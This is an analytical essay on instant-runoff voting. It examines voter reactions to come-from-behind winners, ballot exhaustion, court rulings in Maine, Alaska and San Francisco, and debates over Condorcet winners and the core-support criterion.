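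About two-thirds of Poliquin's first-choice supporters, or 30 percent of voters, chose nobody else, according to FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots*. When he ran against Golden again in 2022, he reportedly sent an email encouraging people to vote for the same candidate in every round.

### One election under three rules

In *Come-from-behind victories under ranked-choice voting and runoff*, Cerrone and McClintock (2023) tested whether the order of finish on first choices affects how voters see the result. They surveyed 3,471 registered voters from October 19 to November 8, 2020, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In a brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group, a network that includes the think tank New America, they explain that they recruited nationwide because Mainers were already divided over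 IRV along party lines.

Respondents judged simulated results of the 2018 race under plurality voting, a separate runoff or IRV. For the runoff and IRV, the researchers also varied whether the winner came from behind. Plurality voting does not allow a come-from-behind win, so for that rule they varied whether a trailing candidate would probably have won if a majority had been required.

Respondents rated the election on usability, comprehensibility, fairness, transparency, representativeness and legitimacy, and also rated their support for the rule. Cerrone and McClintock combined the seven ratings into one satisfaction score and adjusted for age, education, party and other characteristics.

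Respondents were fairly satisfied with plurality voting and with a separate runoff, but less so with instant-runoff voting (IRV). When the winner had not led on first choices, satisfaction fell sharply under IRV but only slightly under a runoff. Respondents did not mind a plurality winner who lacked majority support, which surprised the researchers. Preventing such winners is a main reason for using IRV or a runoff.

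A separate runoff and an IRV count can elect the same candidate over the same opponent. If people approve of that win under one rule and resent it under the other, their ratings measure how legitimate the result seems, not whether the right candidate won. One possible reason for the difference is that a separate runoff gives everyone a second vote between two known finalists, and the winner visibly gets more votes that day. Under IRV, people vote once, and the first totals they see put someone else ahead.

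The combined score also makes the drop harder to interpret. Two of its seven parts are usability and comprehensibility, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been confusion about the rule rather than a feeling that the winner was illegitimate. McClintock (2021) has published the data and code for *Voter Satisfaction Under Plurality, Runoff, and Ranked-Choice Voting* so others can check the analysis.

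Because the researchers varied the rules and results themselves, the survey is good evidence that these differences affected the people who took it. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects among all American voters. People who do paid tasks online tend to be younger and more liberal than the electorate, and statistical adjustments can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. The last days of the survey also fell during the slow 2020 presidential count, when early leads in several states disappeared as officials counted mail ballots. Some respondents may therefore have been unusually sensitive to a leader being overtaken.

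#### Party and familiarity

Republicans were the least satisfied with IRV results, and they were also the most opposed to changing electoral rules at all.

| Share of respondents | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the results under IRV | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Opposed to changing US electoral rules | 65% | 36% | 12% |

Cerrone and McClintock link Republican dissatisfaction to a preference for existing rules. Another possible explanation is the Maine race, where Republicans had recently lost a seat because of IRV. The percentages fit either explanation. They also cover IRV results in general, so they do not show whether Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats to a come-from-behind win.

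Most respondents did not know IRV well. Lack of familiarity lowered satisfaction under all three rules, but significantly more under IRV. Among people who said they were very familiar with the rule they saw, this difference disappeared. Cerrone and McClintock conclude that voters "learn to like" IRV. But the study compared different people at a single point in time, and those who already liked IRV may have been more likely to learn about it.

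*Evaluating the Effects of Ranked-Choice Voting* (Drutman and Strano, 2022) includes more direct evidence from an experiment by Melody Crowder-Meyer, Shana Kushner Gadarian and Jessica Trounstine, which followed the same people over time as they voted in mock local elections. At first, people who had to rank the candidates had less trust in the count and in the officials running it, but the distrust had faded after a second set of ranked elections six weeks later. However, only about 15 percent of the sample voted in the second set, and the experiment did not test come-from-behind wins.

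Drutman and Strano advise caution about surveys of people who are new to IRV, because a single experiment measures only an initial reaction. They note that voters in places that already use IRV tend to prefer it to the traditional method.

### Do come-from-behind wins lead to repeal?

Cerrone and McClintock also examined American jurisdictions where a real come-from-behind win occurred in the first or second election under IRV. In the vast majority, IRV's opponents either repealed it or visibly tried to. The researchers found no such pattern for separate runoffs.

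This pattern is more striking because repeal votes are unusual. Ballotpedia's *History of ranked-choice voting (RCV) ballot measures* lists only eight local votes on repeal since 1965, four of which succeeded, compared with 57 successful local votes to adopt ranked ballots. But a "visible repeal attempt" need not reach the ballot, so the eight votes can't be compared directly with Cerrone and McClintock's record.

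Maine shows why the order of events does not establish a cause. Its voters adopted IRV in 2016, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes two years of litigation and changes before the first use. The news site IVN reports that the legislature also tried to repeal the method, and that voters reaffirmed it in 2018 by a wider margin than in 2016. That vote was in June, five months before Golden's win. According to Cerrone and McClintock, his victory intensified Republican opposition but did not create it.

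Repeal campaigns also happen without a prominent come-from-behind win. Alaskans voted on repeal in 2024 and 2026, although Mary Peltola led on first choices when she won the state's first IRV election. Burlington repealed IRV after a come-from-behind win, but the vote was partly a response to an unpopular mayor.

People can also oppose IRV without having used it. Voters in Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected statewide adoption in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Five states reject ranked-choice voting measures, Alaska retains system after recount*. Exit polls described in Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) suggested that voters found the reform complicated and thought rich out-of-state interests were paying for much of the campaign.

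Close elections may explain part of the pattern. A trailing candidate is more likely to catch up when the leader's margin is small, and a narrow defeat could anger the losing side under any rule. A better test would compare places where a trailing candidate narrowly overtook the leader with places where one narrowly failed to. There may be too few cases, since few American elections have had a come-from-behind winner, and fewer still would have been a jurisdiction's first or second use of IRV.

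Come-from-behind wins lowered satisfaction in the survey experiment even though the election was imaginary, so they plausibly contribute to repeal. But the experiment does not show how often that dissatisfaction leads to a repeal campaign, or whether the campaign would have happened anyway.

Maine has kept IRV despite Golden's win, and its primaries in June 2026 produced more winners who had not led on first choices. FairVote's *Maine releases ranked choice voting primary results* describes Hannah Pingree's win over Nirav Shah in the Democratic race for governor as a come-from-behind victory. Central Maine, a news site, reported that Dunlap beat Joe Baldacci in the Democratic primary for the 2nd District although Baldacci had narrowly led on first choices. It also reported that Republicans still disliked IRV.

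### How voters feel when their favorite loses

When the leader on first choices loses, that candidate's supporters are disappointed, as some voters are in any election with more than one serious candidate. Several experiments have tested whether ranking the candidates makes losing easier to accept. Their results are mixed, and none isolates the effect of the winner having trailed on first choices.

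For *Ranked-Choice Voting Reduces Negative Sentiment in Politician Rhetoric*, Huet-Vaughn and Hou (2026) recruited 750 people through Prolific, another website for paid online studies. Each participant read short statements by three unnamed candidates for governor, then voted under either IRV or plurality voting. The researchers told participants that four other people would also vote, but not that they had chosen those four ballots from earlier sessions so that the participant's favorite would lose.

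In the IRV group, the winner was always the participant's second choice. Participants then rated their feelings toward the winner on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. IRV lowered the average rating by 0.026 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.225 to 0.173), which is effectively no difference. The interval rules out all but a small improvement.

Participants in the IRV group felt no warmer toward the winner than those in the plurality group, even though they had all ranked that winner second. The design should, if anything, have favored IRV, because participants in the plurality group named only one candidate and the winner could have been the one they liked least.

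Real campaigns could produce a different result because candidates may behave differently under IRV. Huet-Vaughn and Hou also studied candidates' statements in voter guides from 59 cities. In the cities that adopted IRV, 7.8 percent of statements had a negative tone beforehand, and they estimate that adoption reduced this share by 6.4 percentage points. The online experiment kept the candidates' statements fixed, so it could not measure any effect of friendlier campaigning on voters.

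*Voter Satisfaction with Ranked Choice Voting* (Barkley, 2025) found that people who ranked candidates were more satisfied with the outcome than people who chose only one, and more likely to consider it fair, regardless of their own preferences. They were slightly less satisfied with the voting method. Barkley recruited 923 eligible voters online, offering them entry in a gift-card lottery, and gave them mock ballots with five candidates from the 2024 election. One group chose a single candidate, and five groups ranked the candidates using different ballot designs and instructions. The more conservative participants were, the less likely they were to find an IRV outcome fair.

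Barkley's findings do not contradict those of Cerrone and McClintock. She compared ways of filling in a ballot, but did not compare winners who led on first choices with winners who came from behind. People can like expressing more preferences and still object when those preferences overturn an early lead.

Gutiérrez, Simmons and Transue (2022), in *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes*, asked people whether they would ever support a democratically elected candidate they had not voted for. They found some evidence that taking part in an IRV election affects attitudes. But Huet-Vaughn and Hou point out that the study did not report a comparison between its IRV and plurality groups, and that about half the participants answered after their favorite had won.

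In another experiment, Sean Fischer, Amber Hye-Yon Lee and Yphtach Lelkes paid people according to how close the winning party was to the one they had voted for. In their summary in Drutman and Strano's collection, they list ranked and proportional systems as having the smallest gap between winners and losers in perceived legitimacy. But the gap in satisfaction with the outcome was about the same under IRV and plurality voting, and smaller only under proportional representation.

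Liu (2024), in *Vote to Give*, measured behavior instead of opinions, using real votes to choose between charities. People who voted by IRV were up to 11 percentage points more likely to take part in a later vote, though the increase varied. This suggests that the unease people express about IRV in surveys need not keep them from voting.

Research on presidential elections offers a closer parallel to come-from-behind wins. Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments about candidates who win an election but lose the popular vote, which had happened in two of the previous six presidential elections. Respondents saw such winners as less legitimate, whatever the margin. Voters may judge a come-from-behind IRV winner by the same standard, that the person with the most votes should win. But Golden got more votes than Poliquin in the final round, whereas a president who loses the popular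 vote has no later round in which to win a majority of voters.

### Would people accept a plurality loser?

None of these experiments tested how voters would react if the candidate with the fewest first-place votes won, as Nick Begich would have in Alaska in August 2022 under a Condorcet method.

Ambuehl and Bernheim's *Interpreting the Will of the People* (2021) comes closest to testing this. They asked 405 participants to choose among ways of dividing work between five online workers, after showing participants how each worker ranked the options. Some of the choices determined what real workers had to do. The table gives three of the 17 problems, with the instant-runoff and Condorcet winners added.

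| Workers' rankings, best to worst | IRV winner | Condorcet winner | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A, B, C; two B, A, C; two C, A, B | B | A | A 96%, B 2%, C 1% |
| Two A, B, C; three C, B, A | C | C | B 61%, C 38% |
| One A, B, C; four C, B, A | C | C | C 70%, B 29% |

The first problem is a small example of center squeeze. Only one worker ranks A first, but nobody ranks it last, and it beats both B and C head-to-head by three to two. Almost all respondents chose A.

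Across all the problems, however, fewer than 5 percent of participants chose consistently by the Condorcet rule. In the second problem, most people chose B, which no worker ranked first, over an option that three of the five ranked first. Most people sided with the majority only when it grew to four out of five. More than 60 percent of participants acted as if a second place was worth over half as much as a first, which favors compromises even more than the Borda count does. The revised paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), concludes that most people care more about sparing others their last choice than about giving them their first.

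Choosing a fair division of work is different from accepting an election result. The participants saw all the rankings and had no stake in the outcome. Voters usually see first-choice totals before anything else, and many want a particular candidate or party to win. They might accept a plurality loser if election officials also published the head-to-head results, but they might also resent that winner more than one who started in second place.

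## Legal rulings: a majority of which ballots?

Bruce Poliquin, the congressman Jared Golden overtook in Maine in 2018, asked a federal court to invalidate the result. Golden had won by 142,440 votes to 138,931. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Decision and Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018), Golden's votes were 50.62 percent of the 281,371 ballots still counted in the final round. But his final total was only 49.2 percent of the 289,624 ballots counted in the first round, or 48.1 percent if the 6,453 blank or wrongly marked ballots are included.

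Poliquin would probably have lost even if the 8,253 ballots that dropped out between the rounds had transferred to him or Golden. Those ballots were more than twice Golden's lead, but Poliquin would have needed more than 71 percent of them to win, and he received only 31 percent of the ballots that did transfer.

In the FairVote article *Alaska election results show ranked choice voting continues to work well*, Otis writes that IRV winners always have a majority in the final round. Barring a tie, that would be true even if half of the ballots had dropped out.

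### How many ballots drop out

Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined more than 600,000 ballots from four American local elections. None of the four winners had a majority of the total votes cast, according to the abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog. Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, lists the study's exhaustion rates as 9.6 to 27.1 percent.

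The table compares the Maine race with the three elections in the case studies. Four elections are too few to show what is typical, but about half of the winners in Graham-Squire and McCune's larger collection also fell short of a majority.

| Election | Ballots exhausted by the final round | Winner's share of the final round | Winner's share of first-round ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's 2nd District, 2018 | 2.8% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
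| Alaska special election, August 2022 | 6.0% | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 6.7% | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | 15.1% | 50.1% | 42.6% |

All four were close, so even a low exhaustion rate left the winner with less than half.

Exhaustion rates can be much higher when many candidates run and voters can rank only a few. In San Francisco's 2004 race for District 5 supervisor, 22 candidates ran and voters could rank three. By the 19th and last stage of the count, 37.44 percent of ballots were exhausted. In *Dudum v. Arntz*, a federal appeals court ruling on the city's system, Judge Marsha Berzon (2011) notes that 16.2 percent of all ballots were exhausted even though the voters had used all three rankings. The other 21 percent came from voters who had left rankings unused or made an error. The city called this race an outlier. In two later races, only 3.4 and 0.2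 percent of ballots were exhausted after voters had used all three rankings.

### Is an exhausted ballot like staying home?

Supporters of IRV, such as the advocacy group Sightline, compare a voter whose ballot is exhausted to one who votes in the general election but skips a separate runoff. Suppose 100 people vote in the general election, 85 return for the runoff, and A wins it by 45 to 40. Most people would say that A won a majority, although 45 is less than half of the original 100. In *Kohlhaas v. State* (2022), the Alaska Supreme Court gives an IRV example with the same figures, in which 15 of 100 ballots are exhausted and the winner has 45 of the other 85.

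Pildes and Parsons (2021), in *The Legality of Ranked-Choice Voting*, show that this way of counting a majority is old. Some states once required a majority to win and repeated the election until someone had one, which took twelve ballotings in one Massachusetts contest. Defenders of the rule conceded that people grew tired of voting and that the eventual winner might have fewer votes than the leader had received in the first balloting. They still considered this majority rule, because anyone who stayed away had chosen to. Parsons is not neutral, because he was a legal fellow at FairVote and had represented it in a Maine case that the article criticizes.

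The comparison fails for voters who use every ranking the ballot allows. Someone who stays home could have voted in the runoff, but a San Franciscan whose three choices had all lost had no way to choose between the finalists. Pildes and Parsons accept this, and suggest that a majority may then be better measured against all the votes cast.

Runoff voters also know who the finalists are, whereas IRV voters have to guess. James Gimpel, a political scientist who testified for Poliquin, considered this unfair to people who follow politics less closely. But some people miss a runoff because they can't get to the polls a second time. Ranking another candidate requires no second trip, so leaving a candidate unranked is more plausibly a choice.

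### Too much of a majority, or too little

Legal objections to IRV depend on whether the law requires a plurality or a majority. The constitutions of 39 states provide that the candidate with the most votes, or a plurality, wins certain offices. Opponents argue that IRV violates these provisions because the candidate with the most first choices can lose. Under laws that require a majority, they object that an IRV winner may lack one.

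Pildes and Parsons answer the plurality objection with the history of the provisions. States adopted many of them to replace majority requirements that kept producing elections without a winner. In Maine, where the legislature chose the governor if nobody had a majority, a disputed election in 1879 left two rival legislatures claiming the right to choose and brought the state close to armed conflict. Maine switched to electing its governor by plurality the next year. IRV does not bring back this problem, because it always produces a winner from a single election.

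They also argue that a "vote" is the whole ranking, which no one can assign to a candidate until the count ends. On this view, leading on first choices gives a candidate no more claim to victory than leading with 27 percent of precincts reporting.

Majority requirements are harder to reconcile with IRV. Only Vermont and Mississippi still have them in their constitutions for statewide office, but state laws impose them on many local elections. Pildes and Parsons think a majority of the final-round votes should be enough unless the requirement's wording indicates otherwise. They point out that courts have long left out people who skip a contest when deciding whether a candidate has a majority. If 5,000 people vote but only 1,900 mark a choice for mayor, 951 votes are a majority.

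That precedent only partly fits. A voter who ranked two losing candidates did not skip the contest, and a law requiring a majority of "all votes cast" for the office could easily include that ballot. Even then, Pildes and Parsons argue, IRV would be lawful. If the winner lacked that majority, the state would follow whatever procedure the law prescribes when nobody has one, such as a runoff.

Texas officials took a stricter view. State law requires candidates in larger cities to win a majority of the votes received by all candidates for the office. In 2001 the secretary of state advised that Austin could not adopt IRV, because a majority meant more than half of the votes before any transfers. The attorney general reached the same conclusion two years later. Pildes and Parsons reply that a city could use IRV and hold a separate runoff only if the winner lacked a majority of all the votes. This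 would satisfy the law but give up some of the savings that lead cities to adopt IRV. Landsman, in *RCV Elections and Runoffs*, names the cost of a second election as one of the main reasons for the switch, and in San Francisco each runoff had cost between $1.5 million and $3 million.

### Federal courts: exhausted ballots still count

The San Francisco case, *Dudum v. Arntz*, challenged only the limit of three rankings. Ron Dudum and five other voters argued that exhausting a ballot was like barring someone from a runoff. Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit appeals court, rejected the comparison because everyone votes once, at the same time and with the same number of rankings, and the rounds are steps in a single calculation. In a real runoff, even a finalist's supporters can change their minds.

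The plaintiffs also argued that the city discarded exhausted ballots. Berzon answered that officials could leave each of these ballots with the last candidate it had counted for without changing who won. In Maine's 2018 race, this would give Golden 142,440 votes, Poliquin 138,931, and the two eliminated independents 8,253 between them. Those 8,253 ballots would count like any other votes for losing candidates.

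This defense puts the exhausted ballots back in the total, so Golden again has 49.2 percent. Berzon acknowledged that an IRV winner may have only a plurality of all votes cast. That was no problem in San Francisco, because no one disputed that plurality elections were legal. But under a law that required a majority of all votes, the same reasoning would count against the winner.

Finally, Dudum complained that some voters had three votes and others only one. The court replied that each ballot counts for at most one candidate at a time, with the same weight as every other ballot. The Minnesota Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 2009, observing that a vote for a surviving candidate counts again in every round. The Ninth Circuit found that the limit on rankings imposed at most a minimal burden on voters, and upheld it because the city's machines could not handle more rankings and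 longer ballots might confuse people.

In *Baber v. Dunlap*, Poliquin and three other voters argued that Article I of the US Constitution requires plurality elections for the House of Representatives. Judge Lance Walker of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine found nothing in the text to support this. Article I leaves the manner of election to the states unless Congress intervenes, and several early states had required majorities. Walker also held that "one person, one vote" does not rule out ranked ballots as long as the system treats all voters equally. He considered Gimpel's criticisms reasons for voters to reject IRV, not for a court to strike it down. The Piscataquis Observer reports that Walker upheld the method again in a later case.

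### Maine and Alaska: when is the count finished?

Federal rulings do not settle what a state constitution allows. Maine's constitution requires a plurality to elect the governor and state legislators. In 2017 the justices of the state's highest court advised that IRV conflicts with this requirement, because a candidate who leads after the first round already has a plurality and should win. This is why Maine's general elections use IRV only for federal offices.

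In Alaska, where the governor must receive "the greatest number of votes", the Alaska Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Scott Kohlhaas and his co-plaintiffs had argued that IRV unlawfully required a majority. The court disagreed, citing Golden, who won with less than half of the votes cast because some ballots were exhausted. Exhausted ballots therefore helped the court uphold IRV, although they undermine the claims of advocates who promise majority winners.

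Kohlhaas's side also argued that the candidate with the most first choices had the most votes. The Alaska Supreme Court held that this candidate is only ahead in an unfinished count. It criticized Maine's justices for treating the first round as final without identifying anything in the state's constitution that required them to.

Maine's legislature then passed a bill, L.D. 1666, to extend IRV to state general elections. To meet the 2017 objection, the bill described a ranked ballot as the voter's instructions for a "tabulation" that ends in a single vote. Before the bill became law, the legislature asked the justices for another opinion. On April 6, 2026, they advised unanimously that the bill would violate the constitution.

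The Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinion of the Justices* (2026) makes the textual argument that Alaska's court had found missing. Under Maine's constitution, local officials sort, count and declare the votes, then send the state a list of each candidate's total. The candidate with a plurality on those lists wins. The justices concluded that a vote is therefore a single choice, counted once, and that the legislature cannot redefine it by statute. They considered Alaska's case different because its constitution gives the legislature broad power over elections and does not describe the count in such detail.

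This argument is stronger than the one from 2017 but narrower, because it depends on provisions that a state with only a short plurality clause may not have. Its weak point is that it infers what a vote is from who counts the votes. Local officials could send full rankings instead of first-choice totals, but the Maine Supreme Judicial Court dismissed that possibility as irrelevant. The League of Women Voters of Maine, which had helped shape the bill, complained that the justices offered little legal analysis and misunderstood the tabulation. The League expected legislators to take the bill no further that session.

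The advisory opinion does not bind the justices in a later case. To remove the obstacle permanently, supporters would need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two-thirds of both houses and a majority of voters.

### No ruling requires a Condorcet winner

In the nineteen-voter election, the winner depends on which state's reading applies. B would win under the Maine justices' reading because B has the most first choices, with 8. A would win under Alaska's because A has 10 votes when the count ends. Voters prefer C to A by 13 to 6, but that doesn't affect the result under either reading.

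None of these courts required the election of a Condorcet winner. In the San Francisco case, Berzon describes Condorcet voting in a footnote and notes that academics tend to like it but that it can elect someone with few first-place votes or fail to produce a winner.

The Maine federal case came closer to the issue, because Poliquin's side argued that IRV can produce "non-monotonic" results, in which ranking a candidate higher makes that candidate lose. Walker's footnote cites Burlington's 2009 election but confuses non-monotonicity with electing someone whom most voters do not prefer. That election illustrates both problems. The district court held that the desirability of avoiding non-monotonic results gave it no legal standard for striking down the law. Gimpel, Poliquin's expert, had found no such result in the 2018 race.

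A state that wanted to guarantee that Condorcet winners are elected would have to pass a law requiring it. In Maine, such a law would probably fail for state general elections, for the same reason as L.D. 1666. The law would use voters' lower rankings to decide the winner, and could give the office to the candidate with the fewest first choices.

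## Arguments of principle: is the outcome a defect?

No court has required a state to elect Condorcet winners, but legislators could decide that a good voting rule should elect them. Foley and Maskin think it should, because IRV overrides a majority whenever it eliminates a Condorcet winner. Hyman and colleagues reply that IRV follows a different idea of majority rule, in which the supporters of one leading candidate have no say between two other candidates. Their reply describes IRV accurately but gives only a weak reason for excluding those voters from that choice. IRV's better defenses concern how voters and candidates might behave under a Condorcet method. IRV can also elect a candidate with low social utility, but that is a separate complaint, because majority rule can do the same when only two candidates run.

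### Majority will, compromise and independence

Foley and Maskin appeal to three principles, which they call majority will, compromise and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Majority rule means that the choice of a majority should prevail. If a Condorcet winner loses, more voters prefer that candidate to the person elected than the other way around. In *Bracket Voting*, Foley calls such a result undemocratic in that sense. The argument assumes that every voter's preference between two candidates should count, even if the voter likes a third better. Defenders of IRV reject that assumption.

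According to the compromise principle, a compromise candidate is better than one from either of two opposing extremes. In Foley and Maskin's example of Red, Purple and Blue, the centrist Purple beats Red with the help of Blue's voters and beats Blue with the help of Red's. This principle goes beyond majority rule because it is a view about what kind of politician should govern.

Slatky (2010), in the FairVote commentary *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*, objects that requiring Condorcet winners amounts to requiring moderates to win. Slatky argues that voters sometimes want a leader who will move the center, such as Franklin Roosevelt or Ronald Reagan. But a Condorcet winner is moderate only by the standards of the electorate. When preferences are single-peaked, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favorite. If more than half of the voters want a candidate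 like Roosevelt, a Condorcet method elects that candidate.

Independence means that the choice between two serious candidates should not depend on how voters rank a third who ought to lose anyway. On the original ballots, IRV elects Red. Suppose Blue's voters, 30 percent of the electorate, then move Blue to the bottom of their ballots but still rank Purple above Red. Purple's share of first choices rises from 25 to 55 percent, so IRV elects Purple instead, although no voter has changed their mind about Red and Purple.

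Condorcet methods cannot always satisfy independence either. In the earlier example, majorities of the nineteen voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If a rule elects A, B's withdrawal gives the election to C. If it elects B, C's withdrawal gives the election to A, and if it elects C, A's withdrawal gives it to B. No rule that follows the majority in two-candidate races can avoid this. When a Condorcet winner exists, however, Condorcet methods elect that candidate no matter which losing candidates withdraw. The independence argument therefore applies to Alaska and Burlington but not to a cycle like the one in Minneapolis.

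#### Candidates who never ran

Recounts of real ballots show that IRV rarely fails to elect the Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin think these recounts understate the problem, because candidates who expect to lose through a center squeeze may not run.

Their example is the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, where the Republican incumbent, Rob Portman, retired. They guess that if Portman had run as an independent, JD Vance would have had 46 percent of first choices, Tim Ryan 38 percent and Portman 16 percent. Given the second choices they assume, IRV would have eliminated Portman and elected Vance over Ryan by 55 to 45. In one-on-one contests, Portman would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 62 to 38.

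Foley extends the argument to party primaries in *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, published in Social Impact Review. He counts 25 Republican senators who reached office after defeating a primary opponent he thinks most general-election voters would have preferred. This criticism applies mainly to partisan primaries, since IRV with an open primary could have let both Republicans in each race reach the general election.

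These preferences are all estimates, because the elections never took place. They cannot show how often IRV would fail, but they do reveal a gap in the ballot records, which cover only candidates who decided to run.

### Choosing the rules first

In *Bracket Voting*, Foley also asks what rule would be fair when voters' preferences do not point to a clear winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule can always produce a result, respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one voter from controlling the outcome and satisfy independence. Some theorists conclude that voters have no collective will apart from the procedure that produces the result.

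Foley answers that a society chooses its electoral rules in a constitution before it holds elections, and that a result is valid because it followed from rules the society had good reasons to choose. He judges those reasons with a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which an attorney must negotiate a constitution for a client without knowing who the client is. The client might be rich, poor, or someone a complicated ballot would discourage from voting. Foley thinks the attorney would want a rule that treats all voters impartially and that ordinary people can follow.

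Foley proposes a tournament in which four candidates meet in two semifinals and the winners meet in a final. The candidate whom more voters prefer wins each match. Officials could work out all three matches from one set of ranked ballots, or voters could return for the final. A Condorcet winner would win both matches and therefore the election. As evidence that Americans would understand the format, Foley points to the 39 million brackets that people submitted for the 2025 college basketball tournaments.

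When there is a cycle, the semifinal draw can decide the winner. If a candidate D, whom everyone ranks last, joins the nineteen-voter election, whoever meets D in a semifinal wins the election. If A meets D, B beats C in the other semifinal and then loses to A in the final. If B meets D, C beats A and then loses to B. If C meets D, A beats B and then loses to C. Foley accepts such results, as sports fans accept a champion who never played every other team.

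His argument is more useful for choosing rules than for criticizing a particular winner. If following fairly chosen rules is enough to justify a result, then Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska was as valid as any other. The case against IRV still depends on the majority-will principle, or on the claim that voters would find brackets easier to understand. An attorney behind the veil might also care how easily campaigns could manipulate the rule, which could favor IRV.

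### Core support and broad support

Hyman and colleagues accept that a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival can lose under IRV, but they deny that this violates majority rule. Two of the four, Deb Otis and Seamus Allen, work for the campaign group FairVote.

They distinguish two kinds of support. One is broad support for X over Y, which comes from every voter who ranks X above Y. Condorcet methods use it for every comparison.

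Core support counts fewer people, and which people it counts depends on the order in which a voting method places the candidates. IRV's order runs from the winner down to the first candidate eliminated, which in Alaska gives Peltola, Palin, Begich. When comparing two candidates, Hyman and colleagues call anyone placed below both of them "minor" and everyone else "major". A voter counts only if one of the two is that voter's favorite among the major candidates. A method meets their *core support criterion* if, in every pair, the candidate it places higher is the favorite of more of these voters.

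| Pair | Who has no say | Core support | Broad support favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola and Palin | No one | Peltola, 91,266 to 86,026 | Peltola |
| Peltola and Begich | Voters who ranked Palin first | Peltola, 75,799 to 53,810 | Begich |
| Palin and Begich | Voters who ranked Peltola first | Palin, 58,973 to 53,810 | Begich |

Begich had the fewest first-place votes, so he was eliminated and his voters' next choices counted in the final round between Peltola and Palin. Peltola had the most first-place votes, but Begich had the broadest support, since he was the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each rival head to head. Whenever IRV elects someone other than the Condorcet winner in a three-candidate race, the Condorcet winner has the fewest first-place votes.

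#### Why only IRV meets the criterion

Hyman and colleagues prove that, ties aside, IRV is the only method that meets the core support criterion. Suppose a method meets it, and let Y be the candidate that method places last. No one is below Y, so every candidate is major. In a comparison between Y and a rival, only voters who rank one of the two first count. Y loses every such comparison, so Y has the fewest first-place votes and is also the candidate IRV eliminates first.

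Let Z be the candidate placed second from last. Only Y is minor to Z, so we leave Y out of the comparisons and count each of Y's voters for their next choice. Z must now have fewer votes than everyone placed higher, so IRV eliminates Z second. Repeating this step gives IRV's whole order, up to the winner.

IRV also meets the criterion itself. In each round it eliminates the remaining candidate with the fewest votes, and core support counts exactly those votes.

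### Does the criterion justify IRV or restate it?

The proof works because the criterion restates the IRV count in different terms. A major candidate is one still in the race, a minor candidate is one already eliminated, and core support is a candidate's vote total in that round. Hyman and colleagues themselves say that IRV and the criterion are equivalent. Anyone who doubts that Begich should have been eliminated first therefore has the same reason to doubt a criterion that classifies him as minor because he had the fewest first choices.

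May's theorem about two-candidate majority rule is more persuasive than the core support criterion, because people can accept its conditions, such as treating all voters alike, before they know which rule those conditions lead to. The core support criterion already includes the order of elimination, and *A ranked-choice election in Maine* points out that a candidate eliminated early may be able to beat one who lasts longer.

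The criterion would do more than restate IRV if there were an independent reason to leave some voters out of a comparison. Hyman and colleagues base such a reason on freedom of association, which includes the freedom not to associate. Parties choose nominees without their opponents' votes, and caucuses in a parliament exclude the other side. By the same reasoning, Peltola's voters should not interfere when Republicans choose between Palin and Begich, and Palin's voters should not interfere when opponents of Donald Trump choose between Peltola and Begich. Hyman and colleagues think Begich's voters were more willing to support one of the other two, since 79 percent of them ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's voters and 64 percent of Palin's.

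But a party primary chooses a party's nominee, while this election chose Alaska's only member of the House. Peltola's voters would have been represented by Palin or Begich if either had won, so they had a direct interest in which Republican was stronger. Many of them also expressed a view. About two-thirds of the people who ranked Peltola or Palin first also ranked a second candidate, a total of 89,753 voters. Begich's voters did so at a somewhat higher rate, but that is hardly a reason to ignore the second choices of the others.

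Alaska's rules also fit the argument poorly. In 2022 all the candidates ran in one primary regardless of party, so the state did not reserve the choice between two Republicans for Republican voters. *The Alaska Model For Democracy In Elections* (2024) describes earlier disputes over the same question. The legislature restricted primary voters to one party's candidates in 1960 and lifted the restriction in 1967. The state suspended open primaries for the 1992 and 1994 elections after the Republican Party barred members of other parties from choosing its nominees. The party chose that exclusion, whereas IRV excludes voters even when no party has requested it.

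The argument also relies on two different associations to explain one result. Republicans are the association that chooses between Palin and Begich, and Trump's opponents are the one that chooses between Peltola and Begich. The analogy with a party primary is even weaker in Burlington, where the three leading candidates came from three different parties, but IRV left out the finalists' supporters there in the same way.

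Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments need information about the electorate that ranked ballots do not contain. They conclude only that IRV can be preferable where a society thinks one major candidate's supporters should not influence the choice between other candidates. IRV applies the same exclusions in every election, whether or not that condition holds.

### When gaining votes makes the winner lose

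Accepting core support means giving up independence. If Palin had not run, the same voters' rankings would have elected Begich. Hyman and colleagues consider Palin relevant to the choice between Begich and Peltola because her presence denies her supporters a say in it.

They also give up monotonicity, because Peltola could have lost by gaining support. In their example, 5,164 of Palin's voters switch their first choice to Peltola. Palin falls to 53,809 votes, one behind Begich, and drops out. Her remaining voters then help choose between Begich and Peltola, and most of those with a preference favor Begich, who wins.

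This result depends on which of Palin's voters switch. If all 5,164 had ranked only Palin, Begich would beat Peltola by 87,859 to 84,615. If they had all ranked Begich second, he would lose their votes in that comparison, and Peltola would win by 84,615 to 82,695. If they were a representative cross-section of Palin's voters, Peltola would lose by about 580 votes.

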